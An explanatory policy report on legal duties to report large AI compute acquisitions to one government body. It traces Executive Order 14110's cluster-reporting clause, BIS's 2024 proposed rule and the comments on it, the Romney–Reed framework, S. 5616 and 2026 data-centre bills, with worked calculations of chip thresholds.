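# Reporting large AI compute acquisitions to a single government body

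## What would be reported, and why to one body

A proposed legal duty would require anyone who obtains a very large amount of computing power for artificial intelligence to tell the government. "Compute" means both that computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised processors working together. Few organisations can afford that, and each of them has to buy, rent or build its compute first. A government that received reports of these acquisitions would know who could train such a model before the training began.

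Until October 2023, only the AI companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, and the US government typically found out about a model when its maker announced it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). That month, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report planned training runs and large computing clusters (chips networked closely enough to work on one job). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting requirement of this kind can have companies notify several agencies or one designated body.

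### How a developer gets its compute

Turning a chip design into a trained model involves several companies. Nvidia designs the H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Server makers install the chips in servers, commonly four or eight H100s in each. Data-centre owners supply the building, power and cooling. A compute provider (a cloud company) runs the servers and rents them out over the internet, often billing by the chip-hour. The developer is the company that trains the model.

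One company can fill several of these roles. Google, Meta and Amazon are large enough to own their compute. Most other developers rent, and outside China they rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company can also use colocation, which means putting its own servers in someone else's data centre.

Rented compute is the hardest kind for a reporting law to cover. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. Even a complete record of chip sales would name the provider as the buyer and could miss the developer renting the chips. The law therefore has to define "acquirer" as whoever gains ownership or control of compute, by purchase, lease, rental or construction.

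### Why compute

An AI model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could ask for reports on any of them. The case for choosing compute comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who say it has four properties that the other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree.

Large compute clusters can be detected from public information. Sastry and colleagues use the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it is visible in satellite images. But none of this shows what the site is used for. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and most AI compute goes to inference, the running of existing models (Amazon estimated 90 per cent in 2021).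 A government can still work out roughly who has a lot of compute, and Sastry and colleagues think it should start there, but they judge the method too coarse by itself.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is very hard to take back. Excludability matters more for licences and bans than for reporting, where it is needed mainly as a threat, since a supplier could cut off a customer who failed to report.

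Then compute is quantifiable. Chips can be counted and their speed is on the specification sheet. No comparable sheet exists for a research team.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent. TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. These shares are several years old and will have changed. With so few sellers, an official could check buyers' reports of most large purchases against the sellers' own reports.

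All of this makes compute easy to observe. How useful that is depends on how well compute tracks danger, and the argument for that is weaker. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, concede that better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the compute needed for any given capability. They also note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. They reply that the most capable general models will still come from a few heavy users of compute as long as more compute keeps improving performance. That supports reporting as a way to watch the frontier, but not as a way to catch a small, specialised and dangerous model.

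### The units, worked through with one chip

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a job, such as a training run, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine can do each second. Thresholds for models use FLOP, and thresholds for hardware use FLOP/s.

NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The chip processes shorter numbers faster, but they are less precise. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate when a network has zeros in a suitable pattern. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its cluster, the rates halve without sparsity, and an early table from NVIDIA (2022) shows the same ratio. Halving gives 1,979 trillion (about 2 × 10¹⁵) operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

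US export controls use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. At 8 bits, the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the speed halves when the bit length doubles. One of the tests for whether the export rules cover a single chip is a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Under the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one.

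The 2023 order and a US export rule of November 2026 use different units for their thresholds. The order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, and the export rule uses 12 million TPP.

| | Counted in 8-bit | Counted in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, one H100 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ |
| TPP, one H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| H100s in a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | about 50,500 | about 101,000 |
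| Power for that cluster's servers, at 10.2 kW per eight chips | about 64 MW | about 129 MW |
| H100s in 12 million TPP | about 758 | about 758 |

Unless the law names a number format, the number of chips needed to reach a threshold in operations per second therefore varies by a factor of two. A company that wrongly used the sparsity figures would reach 10²⁰ operations per second with only about 25,000 chips. TPP avoids the number-format problem for a chip like this one. The last row can be checked against The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which repeats a figure from the news site TechCrunch of about 750 chips for 12 million TPP. That figure can be reproduced only by leaving out sparsity.

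The 2023 order's threshold for a reportable model was 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or under 12 days, to perform that many if it ran at its peak throughout. No cluster does, because chips wait for data and for each other. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak, the run would take about 29 days; at 30 per cent, it would take about 39.

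But a developer with a tenth of that cluster could do the same run in less than ten months. The hardware threshold covers developers who can train such a model in about a month, so those willing to take longer can stay below it. The 12 million TPP threshold catches far smaller holdings, since 758 H100s would need more than five years for the run, even in 8-bit arithmetic. Such holdings are also harder to spot from outside, because 758 chips in their servers draw about one megawatt.

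### What else could count as a high-risk training resource

Purchased chips are the simplest thing to report, but a law that covered only them would leave out much of what a training run requires.

Reserved cloud capacity is the most natural addition to a duty to report chip purchases. A developer that signs for 50,000 chips over two years controls that compute for most purposes, though it owns none of it. Sastry and colleagues observe that even companies with budgets in the billions wait months or years for large orders of compute, so requiring a report when the contract is signed could give a government far more warning than requiring one when the machines are switched on. Reporting at signature would also include orders that are later reduced or cancelled, and someone would have to correct those records.

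A planned training run is an intention, so satellites cannot detect it. The 2023 order covered both ongoing and planned activities. Because most compute serves inference, reports of planned runs help distinguish developers of new models from companies that bought chips to answer customers' queries. However, the government has to rely on the developer's word unless the compute provider also reports. Providers already track chip-hours for billing, and these records are enough to rule out a very large run, though not necessarily to identify one.

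Biological data is the hardest case. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. At 40 per cent of peak, 100 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic can perform that many operations in about 29 days. Hardware on that scale is common, and no plausible threshold for chip purchases would reveal it. A government could instead require developers to report acquiring sensitive biological data, but data is easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues rate it low on both detectability and supply concentration. Compliance would therefore depend almost entirely on developers' honesty.

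### Reports, registers and licences

Discussions of compute policy often fail to distinguish three policy instruments. A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government about an event, such as a purchase or the start of a training run. The company needs no permission and may go ahead even if no official reads the notice.

A register is a maintained record of who holds what and where. Reports feed it, but someone also has to enter resales, breakages and moves to keep it current. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors use to find missing chips. This requires a way to tell chips apart, and they treat a cheap, tamper-resistant identifier as an open problem. A plain reporting duty doesn't need such an identifier. It can establish that a company bought 50,000 H100s in March, but a register is needed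 to track whether the company still has them in December.

A licence puts the burden on the acquirer, who may not proceed until the government agrees. Critics of licensing for large-scale compute say it would raise barriers to competition and invite regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the regulator to their own interests. Those objections have less force against reporting, because it doesn't stop anyone from acquiring compute. Reporting is also weaker for that reason, since a government that receives an alarming notice needs some other legal power to act on it.

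### The case for a single recipient

Suppose a law requires a developer to report once it controls 10²⁰ operations per second in total, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, and requires compute providers to report every contract for more than 10,000 chips. A developer rents 30,000 H100s from one provider, and its subsidiary rents 30,000 from another. Each contract comes to about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is under the developer's threshold. Together they come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is over it. The developer files nothing. A single reporting point would have six jobs:

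- receive the providers' notices in one format and one unit;
- check them against the chip's specification, the site's power supply or the invoices;
- match them with whatever the customer has filed, and notice that it has filed nothing;
- add up the two contracts, for which it must know that one customer owns the other;
- pass the finding on to the agencies with a use for it, such as the export-control office;
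- protect the rest of the file from everyone else.

The case for a single recipient is strongest for matching notices and adding them up. If one provider reported to a trade ministry and the other to an energy regulator, each agency would hold a notice of 30,000 chips and neither would see the total. Structuring, the deliberate splitting of a transaction to keep each part below a threshold, works best when the parts are reported to different agencies. Two agencies could fix this by exchanging their files if they had common identifiers for companies and a legal right to share, but that would amount to a single database with two places to file. The case is weaker for the other jobs. An energy regulator probably knows more about power connections than a new reporting office would, and might check that part of a notice better.

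The first objection is that such a body would hold too much information and power. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to reporting, warn that a regulator with this information in one place would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". They add that staff who move between the regulator and competing firms also take knowledge with them. If the information showed rivals how to advance their own models, reporting would work against its purpose. Heim and colleagues worry that central control over such a valuable resource gives officials opportunities for corruption and companies a reason to capture the regulator.

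Neither objection settles the choice between one recipient and several. Heim and colleagues also say that leaks become more likely as more actors gain access. That favours one well-guarded file over four ordinary ones, although a breach of the single file would expose everything. Their concern about power applies most directly to a body that can grant or refuse compute. An office that only receives notices has less power to abuse, though its records would show a later government where to find chips it wanted to seize or ration.

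Heim and colleagues propose safeguards that include judicial review, an exemption for small-scale compute, and limits on the information a regulator may request. Those limits would do most to reduce the damage from a leak. To match and add up acquisitions, an office needs the owner's name, the number and type of chips, their location and the dates. It does not need the model's design or training data, which would be worth far more to a competitor. Notices of planned training runs come closer to revealing those secrets, so extending reports from hardware to training plans would make the file more useful to the government but also more valuable to a thief.

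## The United States cluster-reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The nearest precedent for a law on reporting AI compute acquisitions is a clause of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the training and the weights, and what they found in red-team tests, where testers try to make a model misbehave. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

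The hardware clause applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster, its location and its total computing power, whether or not they trained any models. The verbs made the duty broad, because "acquire" covers purchases, "develop" covers companies that build their own clusters, and "possess" covers clusters that already existed when the order came out. Commerce could have used that last verb to draw up a starting inventory.

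The order left the definition of a reportable cluster to Commerce, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Interim thresholds applied until Commerce set its own. A cluster was reportable if its machines sat in one data centre, together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, and were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if some pairs have no direct link. The threshold for models was more than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

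The order also told Commerce to propose a separate duty for cloud providers with foreign customers, under a different statute.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden needed statutory authority to impose the duty and relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies and has renewed many times since. Section 705 lets the president require reports and records and obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This expressly includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls.

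In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule and set out its case for using this power. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cyber-security software already used AI, and that the defence industry would have to adopt the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and well protected enough for military use.

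The main legal objection was that a standing duty stretches a power meant for surveys. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in a blog post, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), that agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies, in which they questioned an industry and wrote up an assessment. BIS did one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The 2024 proposal had no end date, and BIS could change its questions as the technology changed.

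The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called this an abuse of a Korean War-era authority. In its formal comment, as Bullock summarised it, the group argued that the government should not use an emergency statute for purposes unrelated to defence production when there is no emergency. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he signed a renewal of the Act but objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

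Bullock replied that the Act does not limit surveys to a single occasion. Congress has also widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, critical infrastructure, energy and space. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

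The reply is persuasive on the text of section 705. The historical examples help less, because supplying gas is different from answering a survey. They show that "national defense" is a broad term, but not that BIS may question the same companies every quarter, indefinitely. The hardware clause also had a stronger legal basis than the rest of the order. Asking who has the machines to make a strategically important product is close to what industrial surveys have always covered, while asking for safety test results is further from it.

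### The proposed rule, step by step

On 11 September 2024 the Federal Register published the BIS proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. BIS kept the order's main thresholds but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

| | Interim terms in the order | Terms BIS proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
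| Training mainly on biological sequences | more than 10²³ operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum | 10²⁰ operations per second | more than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster's network | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's site | a single data centre | no condition |

BIS gave no reasons for changing the network and site conditions. Removing the single-site condition widened the duty, because a company could no longer avoid it by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings joined by fast links. Raising the minimum network speed narrowed the duty by exempting clusters with slower networks. It also let a company get around the threshold by joining two halves of a large installation with a 250 Gbit/s link and treating them as two clusters. That link might slow a training run but would not necessarily prevent one.

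The words "without sparsity" settled one of the counting problems, because a company could no longer use the doubled speeds on a chip's specification sheet. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. But it didn't name a number format, so a company could still measure its chips' speed in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

**Who would report.** The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and any individual located in the United States. The term included universities and research centres. A subsidiary incorporated abroad appears to fall outside the definition, even if a US company owns all of it.

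A covered person would have to notify BIS if it conducted a training run above the threshold, if it was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. "Coming into possession" is narrower than the order's "possess" because it describes an event. Read literally, it would not cover a company that already had its cluster and was doing nothing new with it, although BIS wrote elsewhere in the notice that companies that had already developed such clusters would have to report. BIS also did not define "acquiring", so it was unclear whether renting a cluster counted.

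Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to cover the quarter just ended and any plans for the next six months, so a notice on 15 April would include plans up to 15 October. A company planning to open a cluster of 60,000 H100s on 1 September, enough to pass the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, would have to report it in April, more than four months ahead, and again in July.

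The schedule worked less well for fast decisions. A company that decided on 16 April to take over a finished cluster, and did so in May, would not have to report it until 15 July. A cluster at the threshold can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the company might have trained its model by then. Another buyer might sign a contract 18 months before delivery. If "acquiring" meant taking delivery, BIS would receive no report of that purchase for about the first year. A deadline tied to contract signing would have dealt with both cases, though companies would have lost the convenience of fixed dates.

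After a company filed a notice, BIS would send it a list of questions, and the company would have 30 days to reply. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any further request for clarification, though BIS could extend that deadline. The questions had to cover training activities, model weights, red-team results and other safety or national-security matters, and BIS could add topics.

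That list omits the two facts that the order specifically required about clusters, their location and total computing power. BIS could have asked for them under its power to add topics, and probably would have, but almost all of the drafting concerned models. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a statement by Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible, that described the aim as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". For that purpose, a cluster matters mainly as a sign of who might be training a model.

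A company had to confirm in each of the seven quarters after its last reportable activity that it had nothing new to report, and could then stop reporting. A company whose last notice was in October would send its final confirmation 21 months later, in July.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705 bars the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This gives companies strong protection against competitors requesting their reports, but it does not prevent theft.

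BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. This is a trivial expense for a company that can buy tens of thousands of AI chips. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, a company that failed to file could be ordered to produce the information or face criminal prosecution.

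Of the six jobs of a single reporting point, the proposal handled receiving notices well, because every notice went to one office. It did little for checking, matching and adding up. Suppliers had no parallel duty to report domestic sales or rentals, so BIS would have had no second record to compare with the acquirer's. The thresholds also did not apply to a company's total holdings, so a company could own ten separate clusters, each at 90 per cent of the threshold, and report none of them.

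### What commenters wanted

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Most of the trade associations accepted the aim but objected to quarterly reporting. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and for safeguards. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, acknowledged BIS's expertise in national security but raised concerns about the quarterly requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) found no adequate justification for quarterly reports and recommended annual ones.

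Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to have to file, also took part, and neither opposed mandatory reporting itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

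The trade associations' proposal for annual reports would have undone much of the rule. With one filing a year and the same six-month look-ahead, a company could file in January, decide in February to take over a cluster, train a model on it in the spring and tell BIS about it the following January. Annual filing would be enough to study industrial capacity, but it would not give the government reliable warning of a training run. The proposal therefore makes sense only if the rule was not meant to provide that warning.

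Other commenters questioned using compute as the trigger. The think tank ITIF proposed replacing the compute thresholds with reporting based on a model's performance, in line with draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute. Performance is a reasonable basis for deciding which finished models deserve attention, because danger is more closely related to a model's capability than to the number of operations. But it can't replace a report on hardware, since there is no performance to measure until the model is trained. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* supported compute as an interim threshold that would change over time. It also agreed that the cost of compliance was minimal compared with the cost of the models and clusters, and asked BIS to clarify what companies had to submit.

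Some supporters wanted BIS to go further. Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI, backed the proposal in *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked for wider quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of the companies and a registry of chips. BIS could have used employees' reports or the registry to find clusters that companies had left out of their notices.

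Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS to withdraw the rule, partly because of the risk to proprietary information. Bullock still thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because only a company subject to the duty was likely to be able to sue, and the leading developers had already voluntarily promised to give the government similar information.

### What BIS collected, and how the duty ended

BIS first requested information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024, before there was a permanent rule and two days before the order's 90-day deadline. In the September notice, BIS described the recipients as companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, wrote that major compute providers had also answered.

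The quarterly system never started, so this survey is the only collection under the cluster duty that BIS described. In its notice, BIS did not disclose how many companies replied, how many clusters they reported or where those clusters were. Section 705 keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials learned anything from the survey that they could not have learned from company announcements. Because BIS chose the recipients, a survey of this kind is a poor way to discover a company that nobody has noticed. A standing duty with a public threshold instead requires any company that meets the threshold to come forward.

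President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about three months after the comment period closed. A new order that month required senior officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old one, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The revocation therefore did not end BIS's proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it still on the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda, under "Final Rule Stage". The entry is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, because such agendas can carry old items forward.

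There is no sign that BIS ever finalised the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised, but the summary there is based on a copy from November 2024. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 review of a later Commerce agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention the proposal among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The review covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that the proposal was formally withdrawn, but in practice the duty has been abandoned.

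### Executive authority as a foundation

The one clear advantage of acting without Congress was speed. BIS got a compulsory survey to companies 88 days after Biden signed the order, using a power it already held and a type of survey it already ran. But it did not propose a permanent rule until September, more than ten months after the order, and it ran out of time to finish it.

The duty failed because revoking the order removed BIS's instruction to use its power under the Defense Production Act, not because the Act was too weak. Section 705 remained in place, and with it a strong argument that BIS could send out another survey whenever the administration wished. In October 2024, Bullock had predicted that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration chose to scrap them. The companies did not bring the duty down either, since the leading developers had accepted the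 principle and argued about details.

A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. If BIS had finalized its rule in 2024, the revocation would probably have started that process instead of ending the duty. The duty ended partly because the rulemaking was slow, so the episode doesn't show that no executive duty can outlast the president who creates it.

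Being short-lived is a particular problem for a reporting point because its records become more useful with time. Officials need several years of notices before they can tell ordinary growth from an unusual purchase, or see that a cluster has a new owner. Bullock adds that they need practice deciding what to ask and understanding the answers. Under BIS's design, a company would have kept sending confirmations for 21 months after its last notice of activity, but the order itself lasted less than 15 months.

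A statute could also have failed to produce a working system. A president who disliked the duty could have left the office understaffed or, if the statute let an agency set the thresholds, had them set so high that nobody met them. But the companies' legal obligation would have remained, and repealing it would have required a vote in Congress. Bullock defended the legality of the executive route but thought explicit authorisation from Congress would be ideal. A group of senators used the order's training threshold in their own framework.

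## Bills in the US Congress: one oversight office or several recipients

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published that framework in April 2024, five months before BIS proposed its reporting rule. It outlined a possible law but was not itself a bill. The senators sent it to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and invited comments until 17 May, according to the announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. It covered only the most advanced models and only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

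### Reports from sellers, and four possible homes

Executive Order 14110 had required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster to report it. The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which AGORA reproduces, would instead require companies that sell or rent out a large amount of hardware for AI development to report "large acquisitions or usage" to a single oversight entity. These companies would also have to vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. Developers would have to notify the same entity when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run.

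Together, these duties would have supplied the second record that BIS's proposal lacked. With reports from both providers, the office could have spotted the developer that split 60,000 H100s between two contracts, one in a subsidiary's name, and asked why the developer had announced no training run.

The senators suggested the order's threshold as the measure of "a large amount of computing hardware", but did not make clear whether it applied to a seller's whole business or to one deal. If it applied to one deal, neither provider would report, because each contract is below the threshold on its own. A company that designs chips for its own use would have no seller to report on it, but it would still have to notify the office before training.

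The senators offered Congress four candidates for the oversight entity, with a sentence or two of reasons for each:

- An interagency body on the pattern of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. It would draw on each agency's specialists and keep the agencies in touch with one another.
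- The Commerce Department, which already contains BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The Energy Department, which knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long handled restricted and classified information.
- A new agency, because the risks of frontier models do not fit neatly within any existing agency's remit.

They did not rank the four options or discuss what each would cost. Wherever the entity was housed, they wanted it to combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists on loan from agencies that deal with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. It would also license models before release. The same office would therefore have held records of companies' hardware and had the power to refuse to license their models, the combination that most worries critics of central control.

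The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence, called the framework "an excellent first step". It did not favor any of the four possible places to put the oversight body, and commented on what the body should be able to do in any of them. MIRI mainly wanted models tested for whether they might act dangerously on their own, during development as well as before release. It also wanted outside safety and security audits, which the oversight body might do itself, and wanted the body to be able to change the compute threshold quickly.

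The request about thresholds matters most for reporting. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. If that rate held, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in May 2024 would take about 7 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. About 3,400 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak, could do that run in about a month. That is a fifteenth of the size of the cluster that the order's hardware threshold was meant to cover. The eight-month figure comes from research on language models and may not hold for long, but even at a much slower rate, a number fixed in a statute would be out of date within a few years.

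### S. 5616: an office inside Commerce

On 19 December 2024, Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with his three partners and Senator Maggie Hassan (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce within 180 days, rather than giving the work to BIS or NIST. A new Under Secretary, confirmed by the Senate, would have led the office.

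The bill kept part of the CFIUS option by partly staffing the office from other agencies. Eight bodies would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year: the Energy, Homeland Security and Health Departments, BIS, NIST, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA). The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

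The sponsors defined the relevant chips using four classes from the export-control list: 3A090 and 3A001 for integrated circuits, and 4A090 and 4A003 for computers and other products. This is convenient because exporters already have to know which class their products fall into. The definition has no minimum quantity, so a company selling a single chip in one of those classes would count as a covered seller.

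For data centres, the sponsors kept the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The order had also required fast networking between the machines. The bill defines a covered data centre as a set of machines in one place with that capacity, "including those connected by" a fast network, so the network seems to be an example rather than a requirement. The sponsors did not specify a number format or exclude sparsity, although BIS had excluded it three months earlier, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold would have depended on how the owner measured their speed.

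The office would have received little information. The bill would have required the owner of a covered data centre to report its location and who owned it, but not the number of chips, the total computing power, the date of purchase or the names of the tenants.

Under the bill, sellers of covered chips and cloud providers would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. They would have kept records of each customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). They would have reported to the office on how they were following the standards, not on what they had sold. The only exception was that the standards had to cover reporting customers or transactions that might threaten national security. A provider might therefore have reported a suspicious foreign customer, but would have had no reason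 to report a US developer renting 60,000 chips. The checks would also not have applied to a foreign company's US-incorporated subsidiary, because the bill counts it as a US person.

The bill left out the framework's reports of large acquisitions and its notice before training. Developers would have reported on their safety testing and cyber security, and notified the office before releasing a model. For the two 30,000-chip contracts, the office might have received two addresses, each with a cloud company's name, and no indication of who the developer was.

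The bill would also have been unclear about colocation, because it defines a data centre as a set of machines, which the tenant owns, but requires the name of the facility's owner, who is usually the landlord. The sponsors gave no reason for cutting the sellers' reports. Their statement that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the industry hardly explains the cut, because the duty to report would have applied to large chip sellers and cloud providers, which are mainly established firms.

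Section 5 of the bill gave the Under Secretary a year to set up six sets of procedures, in coordination with BIS, NIST and the Energy Department. Three were for developers' reports, one for data-centre owners, one for sellers and cloud providers, and one for protecting the information. The bill set no filing dates and left any timelines to later regulation. The duty applied to a person who "owns" a covered data centre, so the office would probably have heard of a site only once it existed.

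The penalties in section 9 were heavy compared with the reporting requirements. Anyone who failed to comply with any part of the law, including the duty to report an address, faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could also go to court to enforce the law. Only people who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited faced prison, for up to ten years. The office could prohibit a model after a review lasting up to 90 days.

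S. 5616 lapsed with that Congress about two weeks after Romney introduced it, and the sponsors can't have expected it to pass. The draft is useful mostly because it shows that a single office isn't enough. The sponsors chose an office to receive the reports and provided staff to read them, but they left out the facts needed to identify who was acquiring compute.

### The 2026 bills

Members of Congress returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, mostly for other reasons. Data centres had become a political issue because of their electricity and water use, and a new generation of models had raised concerns about cyber attacks. Under the resulting bills, different information would go to different recipients.

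| Bill | Who files | Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5054 | operators of data centres of 25 megawatts or more | the state, if it opts in; otherwise the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly | water, electricity, backup power, land-use setbacks |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | operators of AI data centres over 50 megawatts | EPA | environmental impacts, including energy use |
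| S. 5061 | providers of frontier models | NSA and NIST | access to the model (NSA); an entry in a register (NIST) |

The reporting rules in Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), cover large data centres whether or not they do any AI work. (The bill would also remove a tax break from AI data centres that lack a green-building certificate.) Operators would submit estimates for the first year at least 180 days before a site opened, and then report annually. States that opted in would send a yearly compilation to the federal government, and the Energy Department and EPA would publish everything on their websites. Figures for January 2028 would not be due until the end of 2029, and might not reach the federal agencies until 2030 if a state collected them first.

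S. 5054 nevertheless has two features that would have improved S. 5616. It warns the government of a new site by requiring disclosure half a year before opening. It also lets the recipients ask the electricity or water utility for the same information, so they can check the operator's figures against the utility's. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent this.

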